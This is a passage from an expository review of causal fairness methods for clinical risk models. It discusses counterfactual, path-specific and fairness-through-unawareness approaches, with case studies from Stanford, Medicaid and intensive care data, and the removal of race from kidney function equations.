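Causal training data alone do not make a model fair. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu and Khalil, 2026) tested TabPFN, a similar transformer trained on synthetic causal models but without the fair outcomes. TabPFN predicted more accurately than the comparison models, but its fairness gains were moderate and inconsistent. The gains were least reliable when a value's chance of being missing depended on the value itself. This can easily happen in health records, because doctors tend to order tests when they expect an abnormal result.

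### Simulated patients at Stanford

Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to apply these ideas to hospital records in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*. They used the records of 129,633 adults admitted to Stanford's hospital from 2010 onwards. On the night of admission, they predicted whether each patient would stay at least seven days (20.1% did) and whether the patient would die in hospital (2.3% did). Each record had 368,117 yes-or-no features, most of which indicated whether a particular diagnosis, procedure, prescription or test order had ever appeared in the patient's chart.

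No one could write structural equations for that many variables by hand, so Pfohl and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder maps a record to a probability distribution over short lists of numbers, and the decoder approximately reconstructs the record from a list drawn from that distribution. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the distribution close to a standard normal distribution.

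Pfohl and colleagues treated the compressed numbers as the background variables U. They gave both networks the patient's race and penalised any association between race and U. To simulate how a Black patient's record would look if the patient were White, they encoded the actual record, then changed the race to White and had the decoder produce a new record and a new outcome.

Pfohl and colleagues extended equalized odds from groups to individuals. Their criterion, individual equalized counterfactual odds, requires a patient's actual and counterfactual predictions to match only when the outcome is the same in both worlds. Suppose a patient stayed nine days but would have stayed four if they had belonged to another group. Ordinary counterfactual fairness requires the same predicted chance of a long stay in both worlds, so the prediction must be poor in at least one of them. Individual equalized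 counterfactual odds allows the two predictions to differ.

Their reason is that errors in either direction can harm patients. Underestimating risk can leave a disease untreated, while overestimating it can lead to unnecessary treatment with side effects. They argue that ordinary counterfactual fairness better suits decisions where everyone wants a positive prediction, such as loan decisions. Unlike ordinary counterfactual fairness, their criterion always allows a perfect predictor.

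The weaker criterion makes more sense for clinical risk, but it permits some of the harm that counterfactual fairness was meant to address. If worse care made a Black patient's stay longer, the outcome differs between the actual and counterfactual worlds, and the criterion allows the predictions to differ too. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that past discrimination may have affected the recorded outcomes.

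The predictor's training loss combined its errors on real patients, its errors on simulated patients, and a penalty for unequal predictions when the outcomes matched. The table shows how AUROC changed as the weight on this penalty increased, with race and ethnicity as the protected attribute.

| Weight on the fairness penalty | AUROC, long stay | AUROC, death in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.851 | 0.893 |
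| 0 | 0.843 | 0.859 |
| 0.01 | 0.844 | 0.856 |
| 0.1 | 0.844 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 0.845 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.843 | 0.800 |

For long stays, the largest penalty weight cut the measured unfairness about a thousandfold compared with a weight of zero, with almost no further loss of accuracy. Without the penalty, the model predicted a higher chance of a long stay for Black patients than it would have if they had belonged to any other group, even when the outcome was the same. Modest penalties removed most of this difference.

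AUROC fell much more for deaths, but fairness may not account for all of the loss. More than a third of it had already occurred with a weight of zero. That part probably came from training on simulated patients or from model selection, because Pfohl and colleagues chose the settings that gave the smallest differences between versions.

Another part of the loss may come from how the hospital recorded race. The groups included 3,593 patients of unknown race, of whom 7.2% died in hospital. A missing entry could mean that a patient was too ill to answer questions, in which case it is medically informative. The penalty would discourage a model from using this information, even though no patient could have had "unknown" as their actual race.

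The causal graph is also a strong simplification. In it, race and U influence everything else, but nothing in the earlier record influences the outcome, so a past operation could not itself shorten a later stay. When race was the protected attribute, the record still included age and sex, so the graph treats them as possible descendants of race, and a patient's simulated counterpart could be a different age.

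### Flipping the recorded race or sex

Some clinical audits use a much simpler test. They change the race or sex in a patient's record, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again.

In *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, Wang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues (2025) tested a model that predicted whether emergency department patients would wait at least 30 minutes, using data from 173,856 visits. The model missed 18% of long waits among women and 24% among men, and 15% among Hispanic patients compared with 24% among White patients. But when they recoded women as men, or Black or Hispanic patients as White, the model's overall performance hardly changed. AUROC stayed at 0.81 and the share of missed long waits at 21%.

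Flipping the race field leaves all the descendants of race unchanged. If a Hispanic patient's ethnicity is changed to White, the record still shows that the patient speaks Spanish and has the same insurance and vital signs. The test therefore detects only whether the model uses the race field directly. Any model without that field would pass, so a flip test cannot detect problems that remain under fairness through unawareness.

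The test can also fail a fair model. The blood test example, with X = 2A + U, shows both errors. For the patient with A = 1 and X = 5, the table compares flipping only A, which keeps X at 5, with the counterfactual, in which X falls to 3.

| Model | Actual prediction | After flipping A | Counterfactual prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict X | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Predict X − 2A | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The first model passes the flip test but is not counterfactually fair. The second is counterfactually fair but fails the flip test, because it uses race to remove the effect of race on the test result.

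Wang and colleagues also reported only overall performance after each flip. Overall performance can stay the same even if many individual predictions change, as long as the new predictions are right about as often as the old ones.

### Steering a model's activations

Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, compared flipped records with a more realistic alternative. They used the Broward County data and a dataset from UTICalc, a tool that helps doctors decide which young children with a fever need a urine test. The UTICalc dataset covered 1,686 children and had seven yes-or-no inputs, including race, age, temperature and how long the fever had lasted.

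The researchers created two sets of counterfactual records. In one, they changed only race, and in the other, they used a small language model to change race and anything else in the record that race would plausibly affect. As a check, they estimated a causal graph from each dataset and discarded generated records that conflicted with it, which removed about a third of those for the children.

They then ran TabPFN on the actual and counterfactual records and compared its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. The average difference gives a direction associated with race. To steer the model, they added a multiple of this direction to its activations during prediction, without retraining it. They did this at the layer whose removal most reduced the effect of race, although the reduction was only 1.6%.

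The table shows results at the steering strength they chose for all their comparisons. A negative change in unfairness means that predictions depended less on race.

| Records used to find the direction | Unfairness, infections | Accuracy, infections | Unfairness, reoffending | Accuracy, reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections, race flipped | −0.154 | −5.5 points | −0.089 | −4.3 points |
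| Reoffending, race flipped | −0.125 | −1.0 point | +0.165 | −2.5 points |
| Infections, language model | −0.021 | no change | −0.018 | −2.0 points |
| Reoffending, language model | −0.088 | no change | −0.046 | −0.6 points |

Steering with a direction found in data on defendants also reduced the effect of race on predictions about sick children. But steering with one direction made predictions about reoffending much more dependent on race. The larger reductions with flipped records are not necessarily better, because flipping a record measures a different and narrower kind of unfairness.

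Most of the improvement came from reducing the direct effect of race, and a developer could achieve much of that by leaving race out of the model. The indirect effect, through other variables, is what makes health records difficult, and it stayed the same or rose slightly in several of the tests. This clinical test was much smaller than the one at Stanford, and it does not show that the approach would work on a full patient record.

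### Fairness relative to a causal model

In these experiments, the researchers measured fairness using counterfactuals from an assumed equation, a trained network or a language model. They did not observe what would have happened to a real person if that person's race or sex had been different. Often they used the same causal model to build the fair predictor and to evaluate it.

A wrong causal model can make an unfair predictor look fair. Suppose a developer assumes that X = 2A + U and averages each patient's actual blood test result with the one calculated for the other race, but the true equation is X = 2A + (1 − 2A)U. For a patient with A = 1 and X = 5, the developer gets an average of 4 and calculates that it would also have been 4 with A = 0. In fact, the patient's result with A = 0 would have been −3, and the developer would have calculated a counterpart of −1 and an average of −2.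 The prediction therefore depends heavily on race, but the developer's test detects no unfairness.

Zhou and colleagues prove a limit on the unfairness that errors in the counterfactuals can cause. If a model's predicted risk rises by at most 1 percentage point per unit of a blood test, and the counterfactual results are never off by more than 2 units, changing race can change the fair prediction by at most 2 percentage points. This limit is useful only to a hospital that knows the size of its errors, which nobody can measure for real patients. Guldogan and colleagues added random noise to the background variables and found that their ranges were still much fairer than ordinary ones, but random noise is a milder problem than a causal model with the wrong equation or missing arrows.

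Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoder may have learned the wrong causal model, so a predictor that passes their test may still be unfair to real patients.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, built an audit for clinical risk models that looks for variables acting as proxies for a patient's group. The audit shifts the suspected proxies towards the average of a reference group and checks whether the predictions change. Because the patients were simulated, the researchers knew the true source of each disparity and could see when the audit was wrong. When the auditor had listed the right proxies, the audit classified all 144 simulated cases correctly. With the wrong proxies, it detected none of the 48 cases in which the model was the source of the disparity, and it gave no warning that it had failed.

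## Path-specific fairness tested on patient records

Path-specific fairness blocks the influence of race or sex only along causal paths judged unfair, so a model can use some descendants of the protected attribute unchanged. Kusner and colleagues sketch such a criterion in the supplement to their 2017 paper, using the Berkeley admissions case as an example. Suppose gender affects only which course people apply for, which in turn affects their chance of admission. They would accept women's lower overall admission rate if we regard the choice of course as the applicant's own. They add that we might then not need to protect gender at all.

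If gender also affects admission directly, through discrimination, it needs protection again, but a predictor may still use the choice of course. Definition 7 in the supplement allows this by specifying which paths are unfair. Any recorded variable on none of those paths keeps its actual value when the protected attribute, A, changes, and the prediction must have the same distribution for every value of A. The definition therefore compares a woman who applied for a competitive course with the man she would have been, applying for the same course.

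Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser's *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2017) proposed a related method that limits the effect of the protected attribute along chosen paths while fitting the model. Kusner and colleagues note that this can sometimes work without structural equations or unobserved variables. They expect it to help less when the protected attribute has unfairly affected many of the mediators themselves, as is broadly true in health records. Silvia Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2019) instead corrects the variables on unfair paths and predicts from the corrected values.

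### Resolving variables and proxies

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) judge individual variables instead of whole paths. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept, such as an applicant's choice of department at Berkeley. A proxy is a descendant of the attribute that we think should not affect the prediction, such as a person's name.

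These labels suit two different starting points. A sceptic objects to every path from the protected attribute to the prediction unless a resolving variable blocks it, while someone with what Kilbertus and colleagues call the benevolent viewpoint accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy.

In the heart-disease graph, race affects neighbourhood, which affects cholesterol. A sceptic who counts cholesterol as a resolving variable can predict from age and cholesterol but not from neighbourhood. Someone who takes the benevolent viewpoint and counts neighbourhood as a proxy must also leave out neighbourhood, and must either leave out cholesterol or subtract neighbourhood's contribution to it. A sceptic who accepts no resolving variables can use only non-descendants of race, so the non-descendant rule is the strictest version of this approach.

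A variable can also carry both kinds of influence. Let E be a resolving variable, and suppose that a blood test follows

X = 2A + 3E + U.

We accept the influence of A that passes through E, but not the direct term 2A. The predictor X − 2A removes only the direct term, but computing it requires A. Without A, the procedure that Kilbertus and colleagues give for linear models can only discard X, which also removes the acceptable influence.

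Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that data alone cannot show whether a predictor meets the sceptic's standard. They construct two causal models that generate the same data and the same optimal predictions. In one, race affects the prediction only through a resolving variable, while in the other it also has an effect through other paths. A developer therefore needs a causal graph as well as a view on which variables are acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues did not test their procedures on data, and they consider it too tedious in practice to judge every path separately.

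### The standard fairness model

A patient record with a thousand variables has far too many paths to judge one by one. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) therefore sorts the variables into four groups, called the standard fairness model: the protected attribute (A); the outcome (Y); mediators (W), which A may influence; and confounders (Z), which A does not influence but may be correlated with. The developer does not need to know how the variables within a group affect each other. In a clinical version in *FairCauseSyn* (2025), A is race or sex, Z includes age, and Y is a clinical decision.

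The model divides the gap in outcomes between two groups into three effects. Write Y(1, W(0)) for the outcome that a person would have if A were 1 but their mediators were as they would have been with A = 0. Then

direct effect = the average of Y(1, W(0)) − Y(0, W(0)),

indirect effect = the average of Y(1, W(1)) − Y(1, W(0)).

The spurious effect is the rest of the observed gap, which comes from the association between A and the confounders.

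In an invented example, a patient's chance of a diabetes diagnosis is 4%, plus 3 percentage points if they belong to group 1, 20 points if they have high blood sugar and 8 points if they are over 50. High blood sugar occurs in 30% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 at every age, and group membership causes the difference. People over 50 make up 60% of group 0 and 35% of group 1. The diagnosis rates are then 14.8% in group 0 and 19.8% in group 1.

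| Effect | Calculation | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 points for belonging to group 1 | +3 points |
| Indirect, through blood sugar | 20 × (50% − 30%) | +4 points |
| Spurious, through age | 8 × (35% − 60%) | −2 points |
| Observed gap | 19.8% − 14.8% | +5 points |

The size of the gap does not show how much of it is direct and how much is indirect. In the version of the Berkeley data that Plečko and Bareinboim use, men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's. They describe one model in which men are 20 points more likely to apply to science departments, where the admission rate is 70 points higher. The gap is then 0.2 × 70 = 14 points and entirely indirect. In another model, the department makes no difference to admission and being male adds 14 points, so the gap is entirely direct.

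We can estimate the three effects from observational data if we group the variables correctly and no unrecorded factor affects, for example, both the mediators and the outcome. But these effects are averages, so opposite effects on different people can cancel out. *Fair Enough?* (2023) warns that estimating effects for smaller groups or individuals is more likely to require further assumptions that the data cannot support. Path-specific fairness measured this way is easier to check than counterfactual fairness partly because it concerns average effects rather than the effect on each patient.

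The definition in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* requires the protected attribute to have the same effect along the allowed paths on the prediction as on the real outcome. Without this condition, a model could greatly exaggerate an acceptable difference and still count as fair.

### Four diseases in two databases

In January 2026, Kashyap and colleagues applied the standard fairness model to hospital records from about 5.3 million patients at a large urban academic medical centre, and to insurance claims from 25 million patients on Medicaid, the American public programme for people with low incomes, in 11 states. They predicted four diseases, each in patients already at risk. This makes prediction harder, because most of these patients share the well-known risk factors.

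| Disease | Patients included | Protected attribute | Confounders (Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | people with ischaemic heart disease | gender | visits, race |
| Lupus | people with a related symptom or prescription | gender | visits, race |
| Type 2 diabetes | an established at-risk group | race | visits, gender |
| Schizophrenia | people with a psychosis diagnosis | race | ten types of visit, gender |

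The schizophrenia data came from Medicaid and the rest from the hospital. Kashyap and colleagues chose the protected attribute for each disease based on known disparities, such as missed heart attacks in women. For race, they compared Black and White patients, although the models also made predictions for everyone else.

The mediators were the rest of the clinical record. For the three diseases in the hospital data, Kashyap and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next event in a patient's history and used it to compress each history into 768 numbers. A logistic regression then predicted the disease from these numbers, the demographic variables and the frequency of visits. For schizophrenia, a transformer made the prediction directly from the clinical features.

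Estimating path-specific effects with this many mediators is difficult. In simulations with 750 mediators and 10,000 patients, the average error was 79% of the true direct effect and 124% of the true indirect effect. Keeping only the 20% of mediators that best predicted the outcome reduced these errors to 46% and 78%, and with 100,000 patients they fell to 11% and 18%. The same selection made the estimates worse in a simulation with 1,250 mediators and 100,000 patients, where the error in the indirect effect rose from 30% to 93%. Kashyap and colleagues used this kind of selection on the real data.

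### How the models changed the gaps

The table compares the effects of gender or race on recorded diagnoses with their effects on the predictions of a baseline model that had no fairness constraint. Effects are in percentage points. A positive direct effect means a higher rate for men or for Black patients.

| Disease | Direct, data | Direct, model | Indirect, data | Indirect, model | Spurious, data | Spurious, model |
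|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.3 | 7.3 | 0.8 | 15.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Lupus | −0.2 | −3.8 | 0.0 | −1.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 1.4 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Schizophrenia | 1.8 | 12.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | −1.6 | −6.9 |

The direct effect grew in all four cases, by factors ranging from 2.4 for diabetes to 24 for heart attack. Kashyap and colleagues conclude that models trained without regard to fairness add their own unfairness, in amounts that are hard to predict.

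The factor of 24 is not very informative, because the direct effect in the heart attack data had a 95% interval from −0.3 to 0.4 points and may have been zero. Some of the growth in the table could also come from how Kashyap and colleagues measured the effects. They turned each predicted risk into a yes or no, using the threshold that gave the best combination of sensitivity and specificity. For an uncommon disease, such a threshold can flag many more people than will ever have it. Suppose that 2% of men and 1% of women have a heart attack, and that a model flags 40% of men and 20% of women. The gap between the sexes has grown from 1 point to 20, although the rate for men is still twice the rate for women.

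The direction of the indirect effects is also unclear. For heart attack, Kashyap and colleagues take a positive indirect effect to mean that a record typical of men makes a diagnosis more likely. For diabetes and schizophrenia, they take it to mean that a record typical of White patients does so, although Black patients are in the position in the calculation that men held for heart attack. Their total effects equal the direct effect plus the indirect effect, which fits their heart attack interpretation. If that interpretation is right, records typical of Black patients raised the predicted risk of diabetes, and the model did not have the bias towards White patients' records that they describe.

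### Comparing the remedies

Kashyap and colleagues tried seven ways to make the models fairer, two of which were designed for path-specific effects. One adds a penalty to the training loss for the direct, indirect or spurious effect, or for all three. The other, causally fair resampling, learns adjusted distributions of the protected attribute and the mediators under which the chosen effect is small, then averages predictions over them.

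Three simpler methods change the inputs. Unawareness leaves out race and gender. Another method drops the features whose averages differ most between groups, and a "greedy" version weighs this difference against each feature's usefulness for prediction. Of the remaining two methods, one penalizes violations of equalized odds and the other transforms the data to hide the protected attribute.

The table gives each model's AUROC, with the direct effect in percentage points in brackets.

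| Method | Heart attack | Lupus | Diabetes | Schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.812 (7.3) | 0.625 (−3.8) | 0.723 (3.3) | 0.759 (12.0) |
| Unawareness | 0.814 (5.8) | 0.726 (−8.9) | 0.722 (4.7) | 0.756 (1.4) |
| Resampling | 0.808 (0.7) | 0.699 (−2.2) | 0.743 (2.0) | 0.732 (0.8) |
| Penalty on all three effects | 0.663 (−3.2) | 0.654 (−0.2) | 0.689 (−1.1) | 0.739 (−0.3) |
| Greedy selection | 0.757 (−0.5) | 0.577 (−0.7) | 0.682 (−1.0) | 0.758 (−0.4) |
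| Dropping the most different features | 0.695 (−0.6) | 0.680 (−0.9) | 0.641 (0.0) | 0.698 (0.7) |
| Equalized odds penalty | 0.479 (−0.3) | 0.618 (0.2) | 0.492 (0.2) | 0.431 (−0.9) |

For heart attack, resampling brought the direct effect close enough to zero that the remainder could be chance, and AUROC hardly changed. The indirect effect was still 10.7 points after resampling and 7.4 after greedy selection. Dropping the most different features cut it to 2.7 points, but AUROC fell to 0.695.

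Whether that would be a good trade depends on what the indirect effect consists of. Kashyap and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the model is tuned to a typically male pattern of symptoms and could miss heart attacks in women. But the mediators also include signs of how advanced the heart disease is. If men in this group had more advanced disease, removing the indirect effect would hide a real difference in risk. The standard fairness model puts symptoms and severity in the same group of variables, so the estimate cannot separate their effects.

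For diabetes, penalizing all three effects was the most accurate method that left no clear direct or indirect effect. Its AUROC was 0.689, compared with 0.743 for resampling. It also produced a slight negative correlation between being Black and being flagged for diabetes, although Black patients in the data were diagnosed at a higher rate than White patients. A hospital that used this model to offer preventive care might therefore miss some Black patients who needed it.

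For schizophrenia, greedy selection removed the direct effect with almost no loss of predictive performance, and leaving out race and gender did nearly as well. Penalising only one effect could make another worse. Penalising only the indirect effect raised the direct effect from 12.0 to 17.7 points, and penalising only the spurious effect raised it to 19.4.

The simple methods thus sometimes matched the causal ones. Kashyap and colleagues suggest that clinical features overlap, so a model can still detect the patterns behind a patient's health without the features that differ most between groups. They recommend trying several kinds of method for each disease, since none was best for every disease. They also say that methods based on group or individual fairness could not maintain reasonable accuracy. This is true of the data transformation, whose AUROC was close to 0.5 for every disease.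 But for lupus, the equalized odds penalty removed the direct effect and had almost the same AUROC as the baseline.

For lupus, leaving out race and gender gave the highest AUROC, but the direct effect of gender more than doubled, from −3.8 to −8.9 points. This is strange because a model that never receives a patient's gender must give the same prediction whenever its other inputs are the same. The direct effect is defined with the mediators held fixed, so it should be exactly zero.

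The likely explanation is that the analysis selected mediators before estimating the effects. If the model uses all 768 numbers but the analysis holds only some of them fixed, gender can still affect the prediction through the others, and the analysis counts this as direct. The unaware models for heart attack and diabetes also had apparent direct effects, of 5.8 and 4.7 points. These are about as large as the direct effects in the baseline models, so it is doubtful how much of the baseline effects was direct either. The unaware model for schizophrenia, built from ordinary clinical features, had a direct effect consistent with zero.

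Calibration also varied between methods. In the detailed results, the calibration figure for heart attack was 0.387 for the baseline and 0.011 after resampling. If this is the usual average difference between predicted and actual risk, the baseline's probabilities were off by almost 39 percentage points on average. A hospital could correct this without retraining the model, but would have to do so before showing the probabilities to a doctor.

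### Visits and earlier illnesses

The standard fairness model lets a clinical model use mediators, but it keeps the main difficulty of the non-descendant rule, because someone still has to work out which variables are descendants in order to tell mediators from confounders. Plečko and Bareinboim include zip code among their examples of confounders, though segregation would make it a descendant of race.

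Kashyap and colleagues treat visit frequency as a confounder, although race probably influences it. This choice makes a large difference in the schizophrenia model, where the direct and indirect effects of race add up to 13.5 points and the spurious effect is −6.9 points. If the spurious effect arises because race affects how often people see a doctor, it belongs with the indirect effect, and the total effect of race on the prediction is about 6.6 points.

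Treating visits as a confounder can also distort the direct effect. Suppose Black patients find it harder to see a doctor and so go only when they are more seriously ill. A Black patient with ten visits a year is then probably sicker than a White patient with ten visits. Among patients with equal numbers of visits, disease would be more common in Black patients, and the analysis would count the difference as a direct effect of race unless the rest of the record captured how ill they were.

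Earlier illnesses raise the same question. Kashyap and colleagues' general template also treats them as confounders, although the four experiments did not need this part of the template. In a study of intensive care, Plečko and other colleagues instead treated chronic illness as a mediator, which is easier to defend if poverty or poor access to care makes chronic illness more common in one group. The two choices would give different indirect effects for the same patients.

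A wrong choice here is less drastic than under the non-descendant rule because it determines which effect a developer measures and tries to remove, rather than whether a model can use a variable at all. The developer may then reduce the model's accuracy by removing the wrong effect, or report that the model is free of racial effects when some were counted as spurious.

### Intensive care in Australia and Boston

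The intensive care study shows how much interpretation these effects need even with very few variables. In *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025) studied deaths in hospital among 1,035,890 intensive care patients in Australia and 38,844 in Boston. They wanted to explain the differences in death rates between Indigenous and other Australians, and between Black and White Americans, rather than build a risk model.

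The confounders were age, sex and, in Australia, the socioeconomic status of the patient's postcode. The mediators were chronic illness, reason for admission and severity of illness. In the table, a positive number means more deaths in the majority group.

| Effect | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | +1.8 points | +1.1 points |
| Indirect | −2.7 points | −1.3 points |
| Direct | +0.5 points | +1.0 points |
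| Observed gap | −0.4 points | +0.8 points |

In Australia, Indigenous patients died slightly more often than other patients, while in Boston, Black patients died slightly less often than White patients. Although these overall gaps had opposite signs, each of the three effects had the same sign in both places.

Patients from the minority groups were much younger, by 13.6 years on average in Australia and 6.3 in Boston, which lowered their risk of death. They also had worse chronic health and more unplanned admissions, which raised it. The direct effect was surprising because, among patients with the same age, diagnosis and severity, those from the minority group were more likely to survive.

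Plečko and colleagues doubt that biology explains this, because the two populations have very different ancestry and the effect appeared in medical but not surgical admissions. They suggest that people with poor access to primary care end up in intensive care with illnesses that a family doctor could have treated earlier. These patients would be less ill than their records indicate, so more of them would survive. In support of this, Indigenous Australians were 182% more likely than others of the same age to enter intensive care for a medical reason, but 14% less likely to enter after planned surgery. Across age groups and types of admission, the survival advantage tended to be larger where the excess of admissions was larger (correlation 0.45). Indigenous survivors were also more likely to return to intensive care.

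This explanation is plausible but unproven. Plečko and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know how common each disease was in the wider population, which would also affect admissions. Still, the explanation shows that a direct effect need not come from how anyone treats a patient. Kashyap and colleagues regard the direct effect as an indication of direct discrimination, but in this study an apparent advantage for Indigenous patients probably resulted from worse care before they reached the hospital. Plečko and colleagues warn that whether an effect is positive or negative cannot establish whether a group suffers discrimination.

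The spurious effect has a similar problem. Plečko and colleagues treat age as a confounder, but they say minority patients were probably younger at admission because of chronic illness and poor access to primary care. If so, race or ethnicity affects age at admission, and some of the 1.8 points in Australia belongs to the indirect effect. Part of the age gap may also come from the Indigenous population being younger overall, and that part could remain in the spurious effect.

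### Who decides which paths are fair

Path-specific fairness requires someone to decide which paths are acceptable, and critics can reasonably say that this leaves the hardest question open. In the Berkeley case, people could agree on every arrow in the graph and still disagree about whether the admissions were fair. Kusner and colleagues suggest that an applicant's free choice of what to study outweighs any cultural conditions behind it. In Plečko and Bareinboim's model, women apply to science at a lower rate, which they attribute to social pressure, though they think it might still be acceptable to use the choice of department.

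One reply is that this is how it should be. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), which returns to the work on resolving variables and proxies, makes deliberate judgements about causal influences central to the proposal, because what counts as fair depends on the situation. The alternatives also involve a judgement about each path. The non-descendant rule treats every path from sex as unfair, including the one from hormones to haemoglobin. Fairness through unawareness allows every indirect path, including one that runs through a doctor's prejudice. If developers have to list the unfair paths, other people can at least dispute specific choices.

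Guided by American law, Plečko and Bareinboim match the direct effect to disparate treatment, which concerns whether a similar person outside the protected group would have had the same result. Disparate impact concerns neutral-looking practices that produce unequal results, and includes indirect and spurious effects. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is necessary for the business, so the law already has a way to exempt some paths. In medicine, the obvious counterpart would be clinical need, but differences in need can themselves result from segregation or poor care.

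Kashyap and colleagues prefer not to exempt any path. They regard all three effects as potential problems and choose which to reduce first based on known disparities in the disease and how much the model has enlarged each effect. They add that clinical experts should help select the final model. Their approach is a sensible way to set priorities, but it relies on estimates whose size and direction are uncertain. It is also subject to Nilforoshan and colleagues' Theorem 1, which applies to path-specific fairness. Under the theorem's assumptions, a path-specifically fair policy is almost always Pareto dominated.

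A single entry in a patient's record can lie on both a fair path and an unfair one. A haemoglobin result depends on sex through hormones, and perhaps also through a doctor's decision to order the test. Most doctors would want a model to take the first influence into account, but they might not want it to include the second. To separate the two, a developer would need one variable for the patient's haemoglobin and another for the decision to test, and would have to judge whether each influence is fair. This is feasible for a model with ten inputs, but much harder when the inputs are 768 numbers that each blend many parts of the patient's history.

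## What happened when clinical formulas dropped race

Since 2021, American medical organisations have removed race from several widely used formulas, including those for kidney function, lung function and the risk of heart disease. The formulas still use measurements that race may influence. This approach, called fairness through unawareness, is much weaker than the non-descendant rule, but it has affected millions of patients.

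### Kidney function

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) measures how fast the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly is complex and expensive, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. The standard equation from 2009 used creatinine, age, sex and whether the patient was Black. It included race because earlier studies had found that Black participants had higher average creatinine than other people with the same measured GFR. The equation therefore estimated a higher GFR, meaning healthier kidneys, for a Black patient than for a non-Black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine.

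The race term resembles the predictor X − 2A from the blood test example. If race multiplied everyone's creatinine by the same factor and had no effect on GFR itself, the 2009 equation would be counterfactually fair, and an equation without race would not be. Both conditions are uncertain. The studies found an average difference but did not establish its cause, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) notes that some of them included few Black patients. Poverty and poor care could also damage the kidneys, which would make GFR a descendant of race.

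Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, tested two ways to remove race. They deleted the race term, as some hospitals had already done, and they also fitted a new equation to the original data without race, which produced the 2021 equation now recommended in the United States. They compared the estimates with directly measured GFR in 4,050 people, of whom 579 were Black. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. A positive number means the equation overestimated kidney function.

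| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 | 3.2 |
| 2009, race term deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 | 7.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 | 7.6 |

Refitting the equation without race spread the error across both groups but did not reduce the gap between them. Inker and colleagues varied the share of Black participants in the data used for fitting, which changed each group's error but not the gap. An equation without race gives the same estimate to everyone with the same age, sex and creatinine, so it can't correct for a difference between groups in the kidney function that a given creatinine level indicates.

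Race-free equations had a smaller gap when they combined creatinine with cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also filter and whose level depends less on muscle mass, than when they used creatinine alone. Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, pooled earlier studies and found that equations using only cystatin C had an average error below 1 in both groups. None of the studies they reviewed had measured patients' social conditions, so the review could not show how much of the difference in creatinine came from those conditions.

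Walther, Winkelmayer and Navaneethan (2022), in *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications*, applied the 2021 equation and its predecessor to a national health survey. They estimated that the switch would move 1.0 million adults, all Black, to a more severe stage of kidney disease and 4.5 million, all non-Black, to a milder one. *National Projections for Clinical Implications of Race-Free Creatinine-Based GFR Estimating Equations* (2022) projected 434,000 new diagnoses among Black adults and 5.5 million fewer among everyone else.

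Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, defends the old equation because it led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and other patients with the same measured GFR. The smaller gap in the first row of the table gives this argument some support. But patients care about GFR mainly because of what it indicates about their future health, and the 2021 equation does better by that standard.

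Gutiérrez, Sang and colleagues (2022) compared the equations in 62,000 adults followed for an average of 13 years. AJMC's *Dual-Biomarker Approach Best for Equitable Kidney Disease Risk Assessment, New Data Find* summarises the results. Among people with an estimated GFR of 60 under the race-adjusted equation, Black participants developed kidney failure at 2.8 times the rate of others. Under the 2021 equation the ratio was 1.3, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

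The 2021 equation lowers Black patients' GFR estimates, which makes their kidneys look worse. The figures therefore suggest that it makes these patients look more at risk, despite a warning in AJMC that it could do the opposite. With this equation, an estimate of 60 carries a similar risk of kidney failure in Black patients and others. The equation that includes cystatin C estimates GFR more accurately, but Black patients still had a higher risk than others with the same estimate from it. One possible reason is that kidney disease progresses faster in people who get worse care. Which equation seems fairest therefore depends on whether we want it to estimate kidney function today or the chance of kidney failure later.

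### Referrals and transplants

The effects on care are less clear than the effects on diagnosis. Stanford's health system adopted the 2021 equation in December 2021. Stanford FSI's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* examined records of more than 547,000 adults and found no change in referrals or visits to kidney specialists, overall or among Black patients. This is not very surprising, because the national projections included only 41,800 additional referrals for Black adults, about a tenth of the number of new diagnoses.

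A small change in estimated GFR can matter a great deal for transplants, because a patient who is not yet on dialysis begins to accumulate waiting time when the estimate falls to 20. If a Black patient had an estimate of 22 with the race term and would have had 19 without it, the race term would have delayed the start of that patient's waiting time, possibly for years.

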